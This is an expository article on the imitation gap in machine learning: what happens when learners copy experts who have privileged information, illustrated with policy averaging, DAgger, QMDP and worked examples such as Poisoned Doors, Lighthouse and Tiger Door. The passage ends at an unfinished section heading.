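# The imitation gap: learning from experts who act on information the learner lacks

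## What is privileged information, and why are learners trained on experts who have it?

In machine learning, privileged information is information that an expert or a training procedure can use but that the finished system will lack when it runs. It matters most in imitation learning, where engineers train a system (the learner) to copy the actions of an expert, which may be a person or another program. The expert often has information that the learner lacks. For instance, a robot in a simulator can learn to copy a program that reads the exact position of every object, and then have to work from camera images in a real kitchen. This kind of training has produced capable robots and driving systems, but it has a characteristic failure, in which the learner copies its expert as closely as its inputs allow and still acts badly. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap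 by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the expert's policy and the learner's the *imitation gap*.

*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) trained a driving program to imitate a teacher in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The teacher received a bird's-eye map taken from the simulator's own records, with the lanes, the traffic lights and every nearby vehicle and pedestrian marked on it. The learner had one forward-facing camera, its own speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and it learned to predict the points the teacher would steer towards. On an open road, the camera image contains most of what the learner needs to predict those points. But if a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van, the teacher brakes, while the learner's image looks just like others in which nobody was behind the van and the teacher drove on. *LEAD* (Nguyen,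 Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes CARLA experts that react in this way to road users hidden from the learner's sensors.

### States, observations and beliefs

The mathematics starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the formulation of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The *state* is a description of the world so complete that, given the state and the action, nothing earlier helps to predict what comes next. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ when it gives each action a probability. The *return* is the reward added up over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later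 rewards count for less, and a policy's value is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

An agent in an MDP always has the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only an *observation* $o$ after each action, which occurs with probability $O(s',a,o)$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. For example, an observation might be a camera frame, and many different states can produce the same frame. The agent's *history* $h$ consists of all its observations and actions so far. A learner's policy therefore has the form $\pi(a \mid h)$, whereas an expert with full access to the simulator follows a policy $\pi^E(a \mid s)$.

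From the history the agent can work out a *belief*, the probability $b(s)$ of each state given everything it has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum applies the transition function to the old belief, the factor $O$ weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

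Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells in a row. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different; the other three look alike. The action EAST moves the agent one cell east with probability 0.9 and one cell west with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells. It takes the action EAST and does not see the goal.

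| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After EAST, before the observation | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After observing "no goal" | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The agent can have reached cell 2 only by a successful move from cell 1, so the probability of cell 2 is 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300. The observation then rules out cell 3, which leaves a total of 0.667, so the probability of cell 2 becomes 0.300 / 0.667 = 0.450. If the agent moves EAST again and still sees no goal, the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

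The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. The best policy can depend on the belief alone, and it may include actions taken for the information they provide, such as reading a sign or asking for directions. An expert who knows the full state always assigns probability one to a single cell, so it doesn't need these actions.

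### Copying, correction, and trial and error

*Behaviour cloning* treats copying as ordinary supervised learning. Engineers record the expert at work and fit the learner to predict the expert's action at each moment. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy. For an expert that chooses actions with probabilities $p$ and a learner that gives them probabilities $q$, it is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a)\log q(a),$$

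the average surprise of an observer who expects $q$ while the actions really come from $p$. If the expert is certain to brake, a learner that gives braking a probability of 0.8 pays 0.22 (in natural logarithms), and one that gives it 0.1 pays 2.30. Some of the surprise is unavoidable when $p$ is itself random. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, subtracts that part:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = H(p,q) - H(p,p).$$

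The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Since the subtracted term does not depend on the learner, minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising this divergence. The order of the arguments matters. With $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $q = (0.9, 0.1)$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.37.

With a privileged expert, the objective of behaviour cloning is

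$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,h)\sim \pi^E}\Big[-\sum_a \pi^E(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid h)\Big],$$

where the subscript means that the expert's own driving, so to speak, determines which situations appear in the data. The expert's probabilities depend on $s$ and the learner's on $h$. The imitation gap comes from that mismatch.

Behaviour cloning has another weakness, unrelated to privileged information. A small mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow and makes further mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can, in the worst case, make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to ten mistakes,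 compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

Later results are more mixed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss (cross-entropy measured on the expert's recorded actions) can need no more demonstrations for long tasks than for short ones. Their result requires a fixed range for the total reward and a policy class that contains the expert's policy and is not too complex. For continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint torques, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed stable, smooth control problems in which any smooth, deterministic learner does exponentially worse in use than on the expert's data as the task gets longer. They also found remedies, including more widely spread demonstrations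 and policies that commit to several actions at a time. In both analyses, the expert and learner act on the same state. More or better demonstrations can reduce compounding errors, but they cannot supply information missing from the learner's observations, such as the position of a pedestrian hidden from its camera.

*DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed for compounding errors. The learner first copies some expert demonstrations. It then acts for itself, the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there, and the new pairs join the old ones in a growing dataset. The learner trains on the whole set and the cycle repeats. The aim is to minimise the loss on the learner's own states:

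$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,h)\sim \pi}\big[\ell\big(\pi^E(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)\big],$$

with $\ell$ a loss such as cross-entropy. Training of this sort is *on-policy*, because the learner's own actions produced the situations; behaviour cloning is *off-policy*. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds some policy in the sequence costs at most $uT\epsilon_N$ more than the expert, plus a constant. Here $u$ bounds the damage from one wrong action when the expert takes over straight afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the best available policy over all the states visited in training. The growth in $T$ is linear so long as mistakes are recoverable. But the guarantee is only as good as $\epsilon_N$, and if the expert reacts to things that are missing from the learner's history, no available policy can match it and $\epsilon_N$ stays large however many rounds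 the engineers run.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no expert. The learner tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards whatever raised the return. Its objective is to maximise $J(\pi)$ over policies that depend on the history. It is the only one of these methods that scores the learner by what its own behaviour achieves. Its drawback is that the learner must search for good behaviour itself. If it begins with random actions, it may go a very long time without reward, and a failed episode gives little indication of which action was at fault.

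### The case for a privileged teacher

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Engineers first use reinforcement learning to train an expert on the simulator's state, then use an imitation method such as DAgger to copy the expert into a policy that works from observations. Chen and colleagues used a variant in which the expert learned by copying a hand-written autopilot. The reasons for training in two stages are mostly practical.

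The first stage, training the teacher, is fast because the state is compact. *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot arm picking up a cube. The teacher receives the arm's joint readings and the cube's exact position and orientation, a short list of numbers that a small network can handle. A learner that starts from images has to discover what to do by trial and error while also training a large network to find the cube. Chen and colleagues call this the difference between "learning to act" and "learning to see". The teacher learns to act without also having to learn perception, and the learner then concentrates on learning to see.

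Copying also gives the learner a signal at every step, as Weihs and colleagues point out, so it doesn't have to succeed by chance before it can improve. If the teacher is a program, it can easily label any state the learner reaches. This makes DAgger practical, whereas a human expert would soon tire of the labeling. The driving teacher could even give its answer for every navigation command at once, including what it would do if told to turn right in the middle of a left turn.

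Mu and colleagues compared the two-stage method with reinforcement learning from images on 16 simulated control tasks. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the reinforcement learner privileged state, but only in its critic, the part that judges actions during training. The two-stage method did markedly better on hard tasks and about the same or slightly worse on easy ones. They counted a task as hard if reinforcement learning on the state itself took more than four million steps, a cutoff they acknowledge is rough. The two-stage method usually took less wall-clock time and gave steadier results, but it had no clear advantage in the number of simulator steps. The pattern still fits the explanation that separating seeing from acting should help most when both are difficult.

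There is also a theoretical reason to use privileged experts. Finding a good policy for an MDP is computationally manageable when there are not too many states, while POMDPs are intractable in the worst case. Song and colleagues note that access to the state during training does not make it any easier to find the best policy for a learner without the state. A privileged teacher gives engineers a good solution to an easier problem, which they hope will carry over. In CARLA this worked for some years, as better experts produced better learners. By 2025, according to Nguyen and colleagues, learners had levelled off well below their experts.

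### Forms of privilege and the origin of the term

The most common form of privileged information is simulator state, such as exact positions and velocities or the layout of a whole building. In navigation research, the expert is often a shortest-path planner, a program that computes the quickest route from a complete map, and the learner is a robot that has never been in the building. Privileged information can also come from outside a simulator. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, count high-precision sensors as another source, and Chen and colleagues cite an earlier off-road racing project in which a neural network copied a controller that had expensive sensors. A person who steers a robot arm by remote control may see the whole table while the robot records only the view from its wrist. For language models,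 the privileged information is often a reference solution. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model that has the solution in its prompt provides the target probabilities for a copy that has only the question.

The term "privileged information" comes from statistics. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, introduced "learning using privileged information", which Vapnik had earlier called learning using hidden information. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs $(x,y)$ of a description and its label. Here, a teacher instead supplies triplets $(x,x^*,y)$ during training, and $x^*$ is absent at test time. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting the outcome of surgery from what doctors know beforehand. Hospital records also contain complications that arose during past operations, which aren't available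 when predicting for a new patient but may help in finding a good rule. For one kind of classifier, they show that an ideal teacher could speed up the rate of learning enough to cut the examples needed for the same accuracy from about 100,000 to about 320, though real teachers can only approximate this. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) later combined this scheme with distillation, the training of one network on another's outputs, under the name "generalized distillation".

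Imitation learning adopted the term, but uses a different kind of label. In the surgery example, $y$ is a fact about the patient that doesn't depend on who is predicting it, and $x^*$ only helps the learner find the rule sooner. In imitation learning, the label is an action that the expert chose using the privileged information. An expert with the pedestrian on its map is right to brake, but a driver with only a camera might do best to slow down a little at every parked van, which the expert has no reason to do.

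## What does a learner get by copying an expert who sees more?

A learner that copies a better-informed expert learns an average of what the expert would do. Suppose that one parked van in twenty has a pedestrian behind it. The expert with the map brakes for that van and drives past the other nineteen, but all twenty look the same in the learner's camera images. In the training data, these images are therefore labeled "brake" 5% of the time and "drive on" 95% of the time. The learner that best fits these data brakes at every van with probability 0.05. Weihs and colleagues call this *policy averaging* and prove that it happens in general when the expert acts on information the learner lacks.

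### The averaging result

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $\mu(s \mid h)$ be the share of training situations with history $h$ in which the true state is $s$. The learner has to choose a single distribution over actions for each history, so we can fix $h$ and look at its contribution to the expected cross-entropy:

$$L_h(\pi) = -\sum_s \mu(s \mid h) \sum_a \pi^E(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid h).$$

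The factor $\log \pi(a \mid h)$ does not depend on $s$. The sum over states can therefore move inside the sum over actions:

$$L_h(\pi) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid h)\,\log \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\,\pi^E(a \mid s).$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the expert's action distribution averaged over the hidden states consistent with the history. This leaves a cross-entropy between $\bar\pi$ and the learner's policy, which is smallest when the two are equal, so the best copy is $\bar\pi$. The result assumes only that the learner can represent every policy that depends on $h$ alone.

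In the van example, a learner that brakes with probability 0.05 has a loss of 0.20. A learner that almost never brakes (probability 0.001) has a loss of 0.35, and one that brakes half the time has a loss of 0.69. The best copy never slows down just a little at a van, because the expert never does.

Song and colleagues describe the copy as a policy that draws a state at random from the learner's belief and then does what the expert would do in that state. It draws again at every step, so it can act on one guess and then on the opposite guess at the next step.

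The kind of average depends on the loss. With squared error, a common choice for continuous actions, the best copy outputs the mean of the expert's actions. If the expert swerves left or right around an obstacle depending on traffic that the learner cannot see, the mean action may take the learner straight into the obstacle. The average above depends on putting the expert's distribution first in the KL divergence. If the learner's distribution comes first, the best copy is a normalised geometric mean, which gives very little probability to an action that the expert would avoid in even one of the likelier states.

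### Why more data or a larger network does not help

Writing the loss as a KL divergence splits it into two parts:

$$\sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big) = \underbrace{\sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)}_{\text{fixed}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)}_{\text{reducible}}.$$

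The learner's policy $\pi$ appears only in the reducible part. More demonstrations give a better estimate of $\bar\pi$, for instance by showing that the expert brakes at 5% of vans rather than 4% or 6%. A larger network can represent $\bar\pi$ more exactly. Both bring the learner closer to the average, but neither changes the fixed part, which depends on the expert and on what the learner can observe. A network with a longer memory can change the fixed part, because it changes $h$ and therefore the belief.

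Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the fixed part equals the conditional mutual information between the expert's action and the privileged information. This is how much an observer with the learner's view would learn about the hidden facts by watching the expert act. For the vans it is 0.20 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), because the expert's braking reveals the pedestrian. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) contains the same decomposition for language models and the same conclusion, that no change to the student's parameters can remove this term. The term is zero only if the expert acts the same way in all the states that the learner cannot tell apart. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) point out in *RAIL* that a single pair of such states with different expert actions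 makes the minimum loss positive, provided that both states occur.

Hossain and colleagues also show that the learner is at least as random as the expert is on average. An expert who never acts randomly can therefore produce a learner that acts very randomly.

The remaining loss is a poor guide to how much reward the copy gives up, though. If the hidden fact only determines which of two equally good routes the expert takes, the loss cannot fall below 0.69 nats, yet the copy may give up no reward. Conversely, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021) warn in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* that even a small divergence from the expert can come with an arbitrarily low reward. In the van example, the loss is small, but the copy still drives past 95% of the pedestrians.

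### Where the weights come from

The average depends on the weights $\mu(s \mid h)$, and these depend on who was acting when the training data were collected. Warrington and colleagues make this explicit. For an expert $\pi^E$ and a data-collecting policy $\eta$, they define the *implicit policy*

$$\hat\pi^{\eta}(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\eta}(s \mid h)}\big[\pi^E(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $d^{\eta}(s \mid h)$ is the probability that the true state is $s$ when $\eta$ has been acting and the learner has the history $h$. Their Theorem 1 states that the implicit policy minimises the expected KL divergence from the expert over the situations that $\eta$ produces. They acknowledge that Weihs and colleagues had derived a closely related result.

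Song and colleagues prove that the weights are the belief from Bayes' rule whenever the data come from a policy that acts on the full history alone. Switching between such policies changes which histories come up and how often, but not the average at any given history.

This can fail in two cases. First, the learner may remember only a short window of observations and actions, as in the experiments of Warrington and colleagues. The same window can then indicate different states, depending on how the policy usually gets there. A robot that nearly always takes the left-hand corridor is probably in that corridor when all it can see is a blank wall. Second, the expert may have collected the data. The expert's past actions depended on the hidden state, so they are evidence about it, and a learner with these actions in its history will treat them as evidence. When the learner is deployed, the actions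 in its history are its own and carry no such information.

If the learner collects its own data, as in DAgger, then $\eta$ is the policy being trained, so the weights change whenever the policy changes. Warrington and colleagues prove that the process still converges if the updates are exact and the policy class is rich enough. After $k$ rounds, the learner matches the final policy over the first $k$ steps of an episode, and the discount factor shrinks the effect of all later steps in proportion to $\gamma^k$. The guarantee covers only histories that the learner reaches.

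Ordinary training uses one state and one history at a time, and the average emerges from the accumulated updates. Computing the average directly would require many different states that share one history, and an agent cannot collect those just by acting.

### Poisoned Doors

Weihs and colleagues built a small task, Poisoned Doors, in which simple arithmetic shows how much reward a learner loses by averaging. In the four-door version, door 1 has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it, and a wrong code earns 0. The code never changes, so a learner can in principle discover it and keep using it. Doors 2, 3 and 4 are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two have a reward of −2.

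The expert knows which door is the good one, opens it and earns 2. For a learner without this knowledge, each unlocked door is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-2) = -\tfrac{2}{3},$$

so the best it can do is enter the code at door 1 and earn 1. The copy does something else. Averaged over the three possibilities, the expert opens doors 2, 3 and 4 a third of the time each and never touches door 1. The copy does the same and earns −2/3.

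The copy therefore earns 8/3 less than the expert, and this is the imitation gap measured in reward. But the learner could never have matched the expert, so part of the gap is not the fault of copying. Writing $\pi^*$ for the best policy open to the learner,

$$\underbrace{J(\pi^E) - J(\bar\pi)}_{\text{imitation gap: } 8/3} = \underbrace{J(\pi^E) - J(\pi^*)}_{\text{price of not knowing: } 1} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi)}_{\text{avoidable loss: } 5/3}.$$

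The avoidable loss is the figure that matters when choosing a training method, because a better method could recover it. With $N$ doors, the copy earns $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which is 0 for three doors and approaches −2 as $N$ grows. The expert still earns 2 and the best learner 1, so the loss from not knowing stays at 1 while the avoidable loss rises towards 3.

Weihs and colleagues also trained learners on the four-door version, using a code of ten symbols with three choices for each, which gives 59,049 possible codes. The pure imitation methods earned between −0.59 and −0.62, close to the predicted −0.67. Each figure is the expected best result from ten random choices of training settings, which probably raises it a little. Reinforcement learning without an expert failed to find the code, but it earned 0, the reward for a wrong code, and so still did better than copying a perfect expert.

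A less artificial case is Frozen Lake, one of the test tasks of Warrington and colleagues. An agent has to reach the other side of a small frozen lake with a patch of weak ice in one of the nine interior squares. It loses 2 points for each move and 100 for stepping on the weak ice, and earns 20 for reaching the goal. The expert, which can see the patch, averages 10.66. The learner can't see it, so its best policy is to walk round the lake, for a reward of 4. A learner that copies the expert heads straight across, as the expert usually does, and averages −26.6. The imitation gap is about 37, of which the learner could have avoided about 31 by walking round.

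Terms vary between papers. Weihs and colleagues use "imitation gap" for the difference between the two policies, regardless of how much reward is lost. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses it for the mismatch in observation itself, such as when a fruit-picking robot with no sense of touch learns from people. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) distinguishes the imitation gap from a "realizability gap", the distance between the privileged expert's actions and those of the best policy the learner can represent. Song and colleagues judge a learner by its avoidable loss, but they don't use that term.

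Reinforcement learning can also perform worse than it needs to. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) works through a control problem in which the agent observes only one of two coordinates. The best policy based on the current observation has a loss 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. A standard learning method moves towards a policy whose loss is a further 35% higher, because its critic wrongly estimates the effects of the hidden coordinate. No expert is involved, so a shortfall like this doesn't by itself show that copying is to blame.

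### Lighthouse

In Poisoned Doors the episode ends after the copy makes one bad choice, but in a longer task the copy can keep making random choices. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional Lighthouse task. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells numbered from $-N$ to $N$, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there in $N$ steps. The learner can see only $i$ cells in each direction, but it remembers everything it has seen and done.

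The best policy for the learner is to pick a direction and keep going until that end comes into view. If the goal is there, it carries on, and otherwise it turns round. This takes $2N - i$ steps on average. For the copy, Weihs and colleagues assume training situations in which the agent's past moves say nothing about the goal. Until an end is in view, half of the expert's labels are "left" and half are "right", so the copy moves at random. Such a walk takes $(N-i)^2$ steps on average to bring an end into view. The copy then knows where the goal is and needs another $N$ steps on average to reach it. For $N = 10$ the expected numbers of steps are:

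| Sight radius $i$ | Expert | Best learner | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 91 |
| 3 | 10 | 17 | 59 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

With a sight radius of 1, a learner that copies the expert takes 81 more steps than the expert, 72 of them avoidable. With a radius of 9, the learner can locate the goal after a single step in either direction, and copying works as well as any strategy available at that radius.

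In this task, the learner could succeed by taking the most likely action instead of choosing at random, as long as it always broke ties in the same direction. It would then walk steadily to one end. But this would make no difference in Poisoned Doors, where all three unlocked doors are worth −2/3, and at the parked vans the learner would never brake.

The source of the data also matters. On the expert's own walks, a step to the right is always followed by another step to the right. A learner that remembers its moves would therefore pick its first direction at random and stick to it, which is much better than wandering. But half the time it would reach the wrong end, and because the expert never goes there, the data don't show what to do there.

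Weihs and colleagues tested the effect of mismatched sight in a two-dimensional version, with the goal in a random corner of a square grid. This time the expert's sight was also limited. It followed the best policy for an agent with sight radius $j$, while the learner had radius $i$, where both were odd numbers from 1 to 15 and $i$ was no larger than $j$. For each pair, they trained 25 learners and measured the average episode length over 200 test episodes. They call the method behaviour cloning, but the training was on-policy. They also tuned the learning rate to favour imitation.

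Copying gave near-optimal results when the expert and the learner had the same sight radius, but the learner did much worse when the expert could see even slightly further. Limited network capacity doesn't explain the drop, because Weihs and colleagues encoded the observations so that a simple linear model could represent every policy open to the learner.

However, the largest mismatches did not always produce the worst learners. Weihs and colleagues attribute this to the shifting training distribution, which the one-dimensional analysis holds fixed. Copying was also less reliable than the main comparison suggests when the learner and expert saw equally far. All 25 runs came within 5% of the optimum when both radii were 1 or 15, but only 52% did when both were 5. The researchers suspect that imitation alone explores too little at these middle distances, where the learner must move around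 to reach places where the expert's actions are easy to copy.

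## Why does the copied policy never seek the missing information?

In the Lighthouse task, the copy wastes most of its steps but still reaches the goal. The only way to find the goal is to walk, and the expert walks too, so the copy finds it by accident. Now suppose the agent could also climb a tower and see the whole row. The expert already knows where the goal is and would never climb, so the copy would never climb either, even if it stopped choosing its steps at random. The learner needs an action that no informed expert would take. Song and colleagues call the inability to encourage such information-gathering actions the most notable documented failure of copying privileged experts.

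### An average of zeros

The argument follows directly from the formula for the averaged policy. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so

$$\bar\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\,\pi^E(a \mid s) \;\le\; \max_{s:\,\mu(s \mid h)>0} \pi^E(a \mid s).$$

If the expert never takes an action in any state that is possible given the history, the right-hand side is zero, and the copy never takes that action either. This is true whatever the weights are, so the copy is no more likely to look when it is very uncertain than when it is almost sure. The value of the information makes no difference either. If an expert climbs the tower by mistake 1% of the time, the copy climbs at most 1% of the time.

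A real network usually gives every action some small probability, but training pushes the probability of an unused action towards zero, so the learner looks less often as it fits the expert's data better. DAgger doesn't solve the problem either. When the learner is at the foot of the tower, the expert's label is still a step towards the goal. If the learner happens to climb anyway, the expert's labels from then on are exactly what it needs, because it now knows what the expert knows. A copy trained on such histories can therefore learn how to use the information without learning to get it.

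Mammadov and colleagues give a small example in which the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells of a grid, so it can move to the goal without turning. A learner with a narrower field of view would have to turn to see the same cells, but the teacher gives no examples of turning.

### Tiger Door

Warrington and colleagues measured the effect of this failure in Tiger Door, a gridworld whose origin they trace to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). The goal is in one of two places and a hazard is in the other. The learner must make a short detour to press a button before it can tell which is which. As in Frozen Lake, the reward is −2 for each action, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the hazard.

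The expert knows where the goal is, walks straight there and earns 6, which corresponds to seven moves. The best policy for the learner is to press the button first and then walk to the goal, for a reward of 2. The copy ignores the button and heads for one of the two places. If it is right half the time, it should earn

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20 - 14) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-100 - 14) = -54,$$

and −54 is the average that Warrington and colleagues report. The imitation gap is 60 points. Not knowing where the goal is accounts for only 4 of them, the price of the detour, and the other 56 are avoidable loss.

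Always choosing the same place would still earn −54. Walking straight to a location is better than pressing the button only if the learner is about 97% sure the goal is there, but the copy walks straight there when it is only 50% sure.

The button is also hard to find by trial and error. Reinforcement learning from images did not reach a good policy within the training budget, although a method that adapts the expert to the learner did. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard learning techniques struggle to produce such behaviour on physical robots. A robot might therefore fail to look even if it learns without copying, but copying also removes the chance of finding the right action by accident.

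### Missing caution

In some tasks, no action reveals the missing information. In Frozen Lake, the learner can't find out where the ice is weak, so it would do best to walk around the lake. The expert can see the weak ice and never takes this precaution, so the copy doesn't learn it. Similarly, the combination lock in Poisoned Doors offers a safe alternative, but an expert who can see the good door has no use for it.

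Warrington and colleagues also built a driving task in CARLA. A truck is parked at the roadside, and in half of the trials a child runs out from behind it at varying speeds. Their hand-written expert is told whether the child is there. It drives at the speed limit if the road is clear and slows down as it approaches the truck if there is a child. The learner has a greyscale front camera, which shows the same scene in both cases until the child emerges. The learner quickly settled on a poor policy with a high rate of collisions. It approached at speed and braked only once the child was visible, too late to be sure of stopping.

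The data for this task includes slowing down, but only for trucks with a child behind them. A driver with only a camera would need to slow down for every truck, just as it would for every parked van.

### Averaging the expert's values

An expert that knows the state can do more than name its favourite action. It can also estimate how good each of the other actions would be, including those it would never choose. A learner could average these values over its belief and take the action with the highest average. This is the QMDP approximation, which Littman and colleagues proposed as a cheap way of acting in a POMDP:

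$$a_{\text{QMDP}}(b) = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

Here $V(s')$ is the best return that an agent able to see the state can get from $s'$. The formula therefore accounts for the agent's uncertainty when scoring the present action, but values everything afterwards as if the agent could see the state.

Unlike a copy of the expert's actions, QMDP can choose a safe action that the expert never takes. In Poisoned Doors, if the expert knows the code, the combination lock has a value of 1 wherever the good door is, while each unlocked door has an average value of −2/3. QMDP therefore chooses the lock, although the expert always chooses another door.

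Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner can arrive at QMDP by imitation. During training, they used an expert with a complete map of the world, which they call a clairvoyant oracle, and recorded how much reward the expert could still obtain after a given action. They trained the learner to choose the action with the highest value, given only its own history. The key step is to group the training situations by history:

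$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,h)\sim\pi}\big[Q^E(s,\pi(h))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_s b(s \mid h)\,Q^E(s,\pi(h))\Big].$$

The left side is the training objective, with the expert's values $Q^E$ computed from the true state. The right side scores the learner against a hypothetical expert that has only the learner's belief and averages the values over it. Choudhury and colleagues call this expert a hallucinating oracle and note that it is equivalent to QMDP. The learner benefits from the belief without computing it, and computing it would be impractical when the hidden state is an entire map. But their performance guarantee is relative to QMDP, so it doesn't bound how far QMDP falls short of the best policy.

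They also describe a case in which the copied policy falls far short. A robot has to escape from a dark room, and it loses reward for every moment it stays inside. It can turn on the light and see the door, or feel its way around. The expert knows where the door is and always guides the robot towards it, so the robot learns to search blindly, which takes a long time to succeed.

### How QMDP undervalues looking

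Three of the same researchers then tried to identify the tasks for which such methods are unsuitable. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, define an *informative action* as one that produces an observation, leaves the state of the world unchanged, and is not part of the informed expert's best policy in any state. Engineers can check for such actions without solving the POMDP. An agent that never takes them loses at least

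$$\text{(return if it knew)} - \text{(return without looking)} - \text{(cost of looking)}.$$

In Tiger Door, this is 6 − (−54) − 4 = 56, the avoidable loss.

Arora and colleagues' main example is a drone at the centre of a three-by-three grid, with a car in one of the eight outer cells. The drone earns 100 for flying to the car's cell. Other moves cost 1, and the episode ends when the drone returns to the centre or its costs exceed 5. It can also climb, at a cost of 2, and see the whole grid. A drone that climbs first earns 96 on average. Arora and colleagues calculate that a drone using a QMDP-type method averages 34.125, which is 61.875 less, by checking three cells in a loop and flying back.

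If the car's position became known after the first move, flying to a neighbouring cell would score 99, 97 or 95, depending on where the car was, with an average of 96.5. Climbing scores 96. QMDP therefore chooses to fly sideways, because its formula assumes the car's position will be known after that move, although only climbing reveals it.

Arora and colleagues make the stronger claim that QMDP never takes an informative action, but their other example, a version of the tiger problem, contradicts it. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, and opening the other gives 0. Listening has a reward of −1 and always reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that QMDP would open a door at random, but by their own formula each door scores 50 and listening scores −1 + 100 = 99, so QMDP would listen.

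It would do so for the wrong reason, though. Suppose that the agent can also wait, at a cost of 0.5, and learn nothing:

| Action | QMDP score | True value, if the agent acts well afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open either door | 50 | 50 |
| Listen | 99 | 99 |
| Wait | 99.5 | 98.5 |

QMDP now waits. Waiting reveals nothing, so the belief stays the same and QMDP keeps waiting indefinitely. In the original problem, it listened only because listening was the least penalized way to put off a decision. A copy of the expert's actions would open a door at random in both versions. The claim that an agent never takes an informative action is therefore true of copied actions but too strong for averaged values. QMDP, which averages values, can choose an informative action, but the information gives that action no advantage over any other harmless delay.

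### When the information arrives unasked

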